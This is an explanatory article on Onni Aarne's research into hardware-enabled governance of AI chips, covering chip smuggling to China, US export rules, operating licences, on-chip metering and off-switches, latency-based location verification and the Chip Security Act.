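# Onni Aarne's work on hardware-enabled mechanisms and governable AI chips

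## Onni Aarne and the problem of controlling AI chips after they are sold

Onni Aarne is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) who studies how features of AI chips could help governments verify or enforce rules about the chips' use. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors made for training or running large AI models in data centres. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful ones to China, but its officials have few ways to find out where a chip goes after it is sold. Aarne and his co-authors propose hardware that would let others check remotely where a chip is or what it is doing, and in some designs would limit what its holder can do with it. Researchers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms, or "on-chip governance".

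Aarne earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki. He then researched compute governance, the study of how access to computing power might be used to govern AI, at the non-profit Rethink Priorities. He has worked on compute policy since 2022, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. IAPS described him as a consultant in 2024. Its compute team's page, *Compute Policy*, now lists him as research lead, as does his MATS biography. A separate IAPS profile still lists him as "Consultant", which is probably out of date, and the heading on his MATS page is "Senior Researcher". Aarne is also setting up a workstream on institutional resilience, and has recently worked on AI integrity (protecting AI systems from hidden tampering) and the risk of extreme concentrations of power.

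IAPS is a nonpartisan think tank that researches AI policy and national security. It accepts no funding from for-profit organisations, according to its *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Rethink Priorities has acted as its fiscal sponsor (EA Forum, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*).

### Where export controls stop

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened its export controls on AI chips, which require a licence to sell certain chips to certain countries or buyers. The controls act mainly at the point of sale, when the exporter names the buyer and BIS approves or refuses. After the chip is exported, BIS has "no reliable way" to know where it ends up, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Smugglers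 often use shell companies in countries outside the controls to buy chips and send them on.

The best recent estimate of AI chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026), by Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI. Juniewicz found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents" (the number of H100s that would match the chips' combined computing power) had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Juniewicz puts the true total higher, at a median of 660,000 with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that range is almost the same as the total from traced cases, so the higher figures rest on inference about undetected chips.

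The importance of smuggling to China depends heavily on which estimate in the range is correct. The traced chips alone would equal roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies a lawful supply of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On that base, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. An earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist was even less precise, putting smuggling in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

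Customs records offer a partial cross-check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls consistent with some $3 billion of smuggled chips. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report a far larger mismatch with Taiwan, with China recording 75 times the server value that Taiwan says it ships there. China logs the country that made the goods and Taiwan logs the country it shipped them to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues rely on price. The Malaysian and Indonesian trade implies an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which they think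 only AI servers can account for.

It can be hard to establish where even a single buyer's chips are. Megaspeed is a nominally Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Grunewald, a colleague of Aarne's at IAPS, compiles the press reporting on it in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited the company by sending people to look for the chips in person. They found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed categorically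 denies smuggling, but US officials suspect it.

In another case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of these servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The smuggling is only alleged, but investigators now depend on clues like this mismatch.

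### US rules for China in December 2026

BIS long applied a presumption of denial to licences for exporting H100-class chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance", which is its arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, is below 21,000.

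The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Sales to China may not delay orders from customers in the United States, or divert factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers.
- The recipient must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export.

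The laboratory confirms that the chips match the exporter's description, but it cannot establish where they are six months later. The policy relies largely on the recipient's own procedures for that.

Few of these chips have reached the mainland. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) that House committee records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, then restricted imports. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November while Chinese authorities withheld approval. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this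 generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason.

Two days later a broader rule took effect. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could generally rent one in a data centre abroad from a company such as Megaspeed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS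 also now requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, though it exempts qualifying American buyers there.

The same rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Morrison Foerster lists no November change that withdraws the January policy on the H200, so that policy appears to remain in force, with Nvidia's deliveries under it halted.

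The remote-access rule is harder to enforce than its predecessors because it depends on who uses a data centre, and it applies again if the operator later changes customers. Neither an export declaration nor a count of the chips in a warehouse can show who the users are or whether they have changed.

### The security features that the proposals rely on

Aarne proposes getting the missing evidence from the hardware. He set out the general case with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain much of what is needed. These features come from ordinary computer security, and most people own a device that uses them.

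**Firmware** is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Everything else on the device runs on top of it, so whoever decides which firmware a chip will accept has a good deal of control over the chip. Manufacturers keep that control by adding a cryptographic signature to each release and building the chip to reject unsigned firmware. CNAS cites the iPhone as an example of the same principle applied to applications, since mechanisms on its chip stop the owner from installing unauthorised ones. In the CNAS design, a protected part of the AI chip called a security module would check the firmware and block the chip from operating if the firmware was invalid or out of date.

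A **secret key** gives each chip an identity. It is a long random number, different for every chip, stored in the silicon. Bank cards work the same way. The payment terminal sends the card a new number, the card's chip uses its key to compute a response, and the bank checks the response. The key never leaves the card, so a thief who records the exchange cannot reuse it. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a co-author of Aarne's, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents describe its key as being directly on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. A determined attacker with highly specialised tools might still be able to remove it.

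**Remote attestation** combines the two. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chip on another continent is genuine and runs approved firmware. The regulator's server sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint and the random number together with its secret key, and sends the result back. The server checks that the signature belongs to a known chip and that the fingerprint matches an approved version. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games rely on the Trusted Platform Module, a component in the player's computer, to prevent cheating.

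Basic attestation verifies the software on a chip, but not what a customer does with it. Customers also have good reasons to keep their data private. A **trusted execution environment** is meant to address both problems. It is a sealed area of a processor whose code an outsider can verify and whose data the machine's operator cannot read. Many phones match fingerprints inside one, so a banking app learns only whether the fingerprint matched. CNAS suggests that a trusted execution environment on an AI chip could let a developer prove how much computation a training run used, or which dataset it used, without revealing sensitive information.

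All of this fails if whoever holds the chip can open it and extract the key or disable the security module. Designers can respond in two ways. **Tamper-evident** hardware keeps lasting traces of interference, like the seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. It doesn't prevent tampering, so it is useful only if someone inspects it. **Tamper-proof** hardware is built to fail when someone interferes with it. Card terminals, for example, erase their keys when someone opens the case. CNAS considers tamper-evidence potentially sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally, and treats full tamper-proofing as a longer-term goal that would reduce the need for visits. But inspectors must first be able to find the chip, and the Megaspeed audit suggests that this can't be taken for granted.

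The everyday examples also make the problem look easier than it is. Google owns the servers it checks and wants the check to succeed, whereas a smuggler's customer has physical possession of the chip, wants the check to fail, and may have a state laboratory's help. A player who cheats at a game is a closer comparison, but has far fewer resources. CNAS acknowledges that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. How much stronger the features would have to be depends on what a given mechanism does and who is trying to defeat it.

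### Main publications

- **January 2024:** *Secure, Governable Chips*, with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, for CNAS. It proposes operating licences, chip-specific keys that someone must renew periodically for the chip to keep working.
- **2024:** *Location Verification for AI Chips*, with Asher Brass, for IAPS. It describes how to check a chip's location from the delay of its replies; the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on export-controlled chips.
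- **2025:** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, with James Petrie, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. It proposes adding a processor and a secure enclosure to AI chips, to verify or enforce rules that can change over time.

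## Licences that a chip needs in order to run

The manufacturer or a regulator would have to keep renewing a chip's operating licence, which would extend export controls beyond the point of sale to the chip's whole working life. Aarne, Fist and Withers make this idea central to their January 2024 CNAS report and compare the licences to the licence keys that unlock proprietary software.

### How the design works

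In their example architecture, every high-performance data-centre AI chip contains a hardened security module that controls whether the chip can operate:

1. The module checks the chip's firmware. If someone finds a flaw in it, users have to install the corrected version to keep working.
2. Where the rules for that chip require it, the module also checks for a current operating licence, which is valid for that chip only.
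3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip.
4. If both succeed, the chip runs. The verified firmware can then enforce limits on its use, or answer a remote attestation request about what it is running.

Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer sells 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia with licences that last 90 days. Forty days into the licences, investigators find that the buyer has sent the chips on to China. The manufacturer stops issuing licences for them. It does not have to find the chips or send them a signal, which would be useless if they had no internet connection. The chips work for another 50 days, and then each security module blocks its own chip. A licence from another machine would not help the new holder. Shorter licences would reduce the time the chips keep working, but lawful customers would have to renew more often, and any failed renewal would leave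 expensive hardware idle.

Somebody still has to discover the diversion, because a shell company that kept requesting renewals in the original buyer's name would otherwise keep getting them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which Fist wrote with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, therefore suggests basing the licensing decision on verification, such as a check on the chip's location. Licensing also does nothing about chips that smugglers have already moved. A firmware update could in principle add a basic form of licensing to existing chips, but someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

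Attesting to how a chip is used is harder than checking its licence. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, and his colleagues found detailed verification of workloads "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer engineer at the University of Chester. An operating licence can work without this verification, because the issuer needs to know which chip a request comes from and who has the chip, but not what it is computing.

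### RAND's metered version

Ten days after the CNAS report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which proposed a closely related scheme called "offline licensing". Each licence would authorise a fixed amount of computation, which the chip would use up as it ran.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into licences, meters and throttling. The licence is a signed message that states how much work the chip may do. It can also carry the chip's identity number and a serial number for the licence, so that the chip can reject a licence meant for another chip or one it has already used. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). In an earlier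 paper, Petrie favours clock cycles because they are easy to track, relatively hard to falsify and a fair proxy for the computation in a training run. Nvidia's H100 already counts several of these quantities, though for debugging rather than enforcement.

When the allowance runs out, RAND's version throttles the chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. At that rate, 10,000 diverted chips would do the work of about 100, which would be useless for training a large model but enough to keep a machine responsive while its operator sorted out a late renewal. One disadvantage of metering is that a smuggler can ship a chip switched off without using up its remaining allowance.

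Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock functions on processors they own. This makes the basic idea commercially credible, but Intel's customers have much less reason to bypass the licensing than a company that cannot lawfully buy the chip at all.

### Three kinds of attacker

The security a licensing mechanism needs depends on who is trying to bypass it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt in their analysis. In one, the minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. A large cloud company that depends on American suppliers might be such an attacker. Existing security features, with better protection against software attacks, could be adequate in this setting.

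In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but don't want to be caught. Tamper-evident hardware suits this setting because attackers will hesitate to leave marks that an inspector could find. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered, so the hardware itself has to defeat the attack, or at least make it cost more than the chips are worth.

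CNAS proposes to introduce the mechanism in stages, in roughly this order. Manufacturers would first send out firmware updates with an early form of the licence, as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. They would then make the chips tamper-evident and, in later generations, work towards tamper-proofing. The Commerce Department could grant export licences for riskier destinations as the chips became more secure.

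A smuggled chip does not follow the stages. Its first buyer may be a covert adversary whom an inspector can visit, but no American inspector will check the chip for marks of tampering once it is in a Chinese data centre. For export controls, the licence therefore matters most in the openly adversarial setting, where today's security features are least adequate.

Ansari thinks this objection sets too high a standard. He argues that even a state laboratory that can defeat the protection on one chip would find it too expensive to repeat the work on the thousands needed for frontier training. He would accept hardware that makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and that leaves traces when a state attacks it. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for signs of interference. The cost argument holds for smuggled chips,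 as long as the attack must be repeated on each chip. The comparison with nuclear inspection fails because it assumes a government that has agreed to let inspectors in.

### Petrie's distributed off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across a chip, because a single security module would give an attacker a single target. Each block independently checks for permission and controls a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as some of its addition or the routing of data. The design is meant to ensure that an attacker would have to repeat the work of defeating the security even within one chip.

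Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs that number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block verifies the signature and adds to its "usage allowance", which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. At zero the block stops doing its share of the work, and the chip's results become wrong. As with remote attestation, the fresh number prevents the reuse of old licences. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new number matches one from 36 trillion earlier licences is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The block stores only the public key, which can verify licences but not create them, so the chip holds no secret that could be stolen.

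Petrie's design aims to force an attacker to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas attackers of computer systems usually need only one vulnerability. This redundancy only helps if the blocks fail separately, because a shared design flaw would let an attacker defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several independently designed types, including some that use no random numbers and some that use no cryptography.

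Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts the estimate, because experience with bank cards and payment terminals suggests that the necessary protections take up much more space. But even if each block were four times as large, 10,000 of them would occupy only 2% of the chip. The extra design and testing work seems a bigger drawback than the area.

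Petrie acknowledges several other problems. Only new chips could have the blocks, and leading designers would have to cooperate. A faulty block could stop a lawful customer's work. Each renewal would send roughly 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and operators who keep their machines offline for security may not accept that. Because allowances return to zero at power-on, a data centre would need new licences after every power cut.

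The main attacker Petrie has in mind is a secret, privately run project with about $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats an openly hostile state as the "ambitious" case. China's government would fall into that second category if it chose to help, so the design's main security target does not cover the hardest export-control case.

### How close the technology is

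In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to 4 years of technical work, mostly on protection against tampering. Ansari reports that they allow another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If the firms had started in January 2024, the mechanism would have reached wide use five and a half to eight years later, between mid-2029 and early 2032.

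In an April 2026 assessment, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. The ratings for the parts of an operating-licence system differ widely.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a hostile state | Requires R&D |
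| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

"Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The enforcement part of the CNAS report's design was therefore still unbuilt more than two years after the report. Ansari takes the more cautious view where sources disagree, and he bases his ratings on published literature, so he could have missed confidential work inside a chip company. Still, a regulator could not rely much on a private prototype until outsiders had tested it.

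Delay also weakens the case for building the mechanism. Governments can impose a licence check because very few companies make the most advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to change that. A Chinese-designed chip would carry no American licence check. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability, so older chips without the check stay useful for longer.

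### What became of the recommendations

CNAS asked the White House to issue an executive order creating an interagency working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The group's task would be to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips.

The report proposed that the Commerce Department encourage chip firms to do the engineering by promising them access to export markets if they added specified security features. The idea came from vaccine policy, where governments promise to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. The department might, for example, agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The report also recommended that the government pay outsiders to attack the chips before anyone relied on them, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in existing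 products.

The US government has shown interest in the subject but has not adopted this programme. In October 2023 BIS had already asked for hardware solutions that could limit the training of large models, and said that chips with them might be exempt from some controls. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill directing the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control, a much smaller step than setting up a working group with orders to get them built. In December 2024 CNAS again urged the government to fund research, set standards, reward people for finding flaws, and tie export licences to security features.

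BIS then gave Nvidia part of the proposed reward, easier treatment, under its January 2026 policy on the H200, without requiring the company to build an operating licence into the chip.

### Kill switches and back doors

Critics of operating licences often call them kill switches or back doors. A kill switch lets an outsider stop a system, whereas a back door gives an outsider hidden access to the system or its data.

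The standard example of a back door is the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that gave officials a built-in way to read private data, and CNAS cites it as a design to avoid. An operating licence does not need a back door, because the issuer has no reason to see the customer's data.

The objection that offline licensing amounts to a kill switch is harder to answer. The December 2024 CNAS paper maintains that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and its authors say they do not advocate one. The issuer cannot stop a chip in the middle of a licence, but it can refuse the next licence, and the chip then stops or becomes very slow. A 90-day licence gives the holder time to appeal or to move work elsewhere. The daily licences that Petrie uses in some of his calculations differ little from a kill switch, and Petrie himself calls his design an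 "off-switch".

This became a diplomatic problem on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a 5 August post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued that the company should not build such controls because hackers could exploit them. He rejected the comparison with phones, saying that a phone's owner chooses whether to use features such as remote wiping.

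Reber's distinction is a fair reply to the everyday examples in the CNAS report, because an export-control licence restrains the chip's owner. His security argument also has some merit. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would eventually disable every chip that depended on them. Petrie proposes backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign together. These measures reduce the danger but create more ways for an ordinary renewal to fail. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government can disable by not renewing its licence.

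Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield have warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench existing inequalities of power, as Ansari reports. Ansari regards the problem as political and doubts that better engineering can remove it. Countries that import chips will resist a system that lets the United States switch off their data centres, even if they do not intend to break the rules. Requiring several governments to agree before a licence lapses would make the system easier to accept, but nobody has yet designed this in detail. It would also slow enforcement, and any government with a veto could keep a smuggler's chips running.

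## Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Location verification is a milder measure than an operating licence, because the chip only has to answer a message and nobody needs the power to switch it off. It could also supply the location check that a licensing scheme needs. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Aarne propose timing how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. They think chipmakers could add this feature to current chips through software.

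### How the check works

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies quickly must be close. The check is in effect remote attestation with a timer. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. It multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal to find how far away the chip could be.

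The greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark, in kilometres, is D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way time in milliseconds. The chip may be much closer, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. The measured time also includes the time the chip spends signing, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to D. The landmark can do all the timing with its own clock, so the chip does not need an accurate one.

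GPS is far more precise than timing, often to within a few metres, but its civilian signal is unencrypted and easy to fake. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, undetected by its instruments. GPS reception is also poor inside data centres. Network addresses are also unreliable, because whoever holds a chip can relay its traffic through another country. The advantage of timing is that no relay can make a signal arrive faster than its medium allows.

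### Two cases with a landmark in Osaka

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with real network measurements. They suppose that a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The company either installs the chip in Tokyo or resells it to a Chinese firm that installs it in Shanghai. The table also includes a stricter version of the test, which uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond.

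| Chip's true location | One-way time | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km (rules out China) | 1,400 km (does not) |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km (does not rule out China) | 7,272 km (does not) |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, and no part of China is that close. Part of North Korea is, but Brass and Aarne think it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reply so fast, given the country's poor connections. The Shanghai chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km, which includes all of Japan and most of China. The company has therefore failed to show that this chip is outside China, which would give an investigator a reason to look further but would not prove that the chip is there.

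The stricter test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no link can exceed, because some links are faster than fibre and a determined holder might use one. But this assumption also gives every chip a larger circle. The Tokyo chip's circle grows to 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, so an honest company fails the test.

The nearest Chinese territory, beside the Russian and North Korean borders, is roughly 960 km from Osaka. To rule out China, a chip would have to reply within 4.8 ms if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, or 3.2 ms at vacuum speed. The Tokyo chip replied in 4.665 ms, which barely meets the fibre limit and clearly misses the vacuum limit. After trying the vacuum-speed test on other real measurements, Brass and Aarne expect it to often fail chips that are not in China, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases".

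The Tokyo chip's pass at fibre speed is also doubtful, because the published times are for ordinary messages between data centres and don't include signing. If signing took 0.3 ms, the chip would miss the easier deadline too. The remedy is a closer landmark, such as one in Tokyo, which the example deliberately leaves out. Replies from within the city should reach it in about a millisecond, so it would rule out China at either speed.

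### Ruling out a country and finding a chip

Showing that a chip is not in China is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, because it takes only one landmark close enough to the chip to rule out the banned countries. Finding a chip takes several landmarks. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and software estimates the chip's position from where the circles overlap. The best recent methods have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed, but errors can reach about 1,000 km elsewhere.

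Irregular routes cause much of the error. Brass and Aarne report an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul. A system that estimated positions from these times would make large errors. In the simpler test, a slow route can make a correctly located chip look suspicious, but it cannot make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place.

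The number of landmarks therefore depends on how close the banned countries are. Brass and Aarne think several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark might cover only one large city or subregion. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdansk would have to reply to a landmark there within half a millisecond to show that it isn't in Kaliningrad.

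Malaysia, a common route for smuggled chips, is a better prospect. Mainland China and Hainan are more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur. A landmark there could rule them out if a chip replied within 9 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or 6 ms, assuming vacuum speed. A Malaysian data centre with a good connection should usually meet either limit, so the stricter 6 ms test might be practical there.

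### What happens when the holder cheats

A well-resourced holder can distort the timings, and Brass and Aarne accept that their method would not reliably locate every determined adversary's chips. They suggest several defences, the simplest of which is to count any reply that arrives after a firm time limit as a failure. The holder then gains nothing by delaying a reply, because a delay can only make the chip look further from the landmark.

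They would combine this with a central registry of each chip's identity, buyer and intended location. A smuggler would then find it hard to keep up a false location unless the chip was registered close to where it really was. Adding landmarks near those places would make deception harder, but it would cost more, and a hostile government might take over any landmarks within its reach.

Brass and Aarne also argue that an imperfect check is still useful, like a spam filter that stops careless senders but misses some skilled ones. They expect the check to deter companies that fear discovery. A hostile state would not mind discovery, but it would have to keep up the deception on every chip and might make mistakes.

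The registry is probably the most important of these defences for export controls. A chip smuggled through a shell company may never reply to a landmark. Officials would notice the missing replies only if they had a record of the chip and expected it to respond, and someone would still have to investigate.

This depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer for the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

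### Can it cost less than $1 million?

Brass and Aarne estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They expect it to need at most several dozen landmark servers. Their "extremely tentative" figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it.

With 36 landmarks, those figures give a total of $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, and $414,000 to about $1.3 million over five. The claim therefore holds for three years, and for five except near the top of the range. But the itemised costs cover only the servers, not the work of writing and testing the chips' software, the staff to run the system or the investigators to follow up its warnings.

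IAPS later produced a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each annually, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). The article applies the original $1 million figure to the firmware update alone, whereas Brass and Aarne meant the whole system. A new server network might not be necessary, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks.

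Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reach a similar view in *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They judge that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The 2024 report's phrase "relatively cheap" now looks optimistic for a worldwide system. Even so, $12.5 million a year is less than 0.3% of the $4.6 billion of chips that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, so cost is not the strongest objection.

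### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representative Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for AI chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose this requirement, instead of the 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable.

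Under the bill, the department could choose to check a chip's location by timing its replies, or it could instead accept periodic inspections or statements from the companies. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a holder with enough warning could move incriminating chips in or out before the inspectors came. Nvidia's trouble finding Megaspeed's chips suggests this weakness is real. If the department relied on inspections alone, the act could take effect without the technology that Brass and Aarne describe.

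The Chip Security Act was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 18 November Rehman described the act as still under negotiation, with the final defence text due in December. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the defence bill.

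For its article on the bill, Transformer interviewed Grunewald and used IAPS's cost estimates, but it did not name Aarne. This coverage does not show that IAPS's research influenced the bill. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, had his own grounds for supporting it. He said in May 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

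### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 it described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's representatives reportedly took a different view in private. Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

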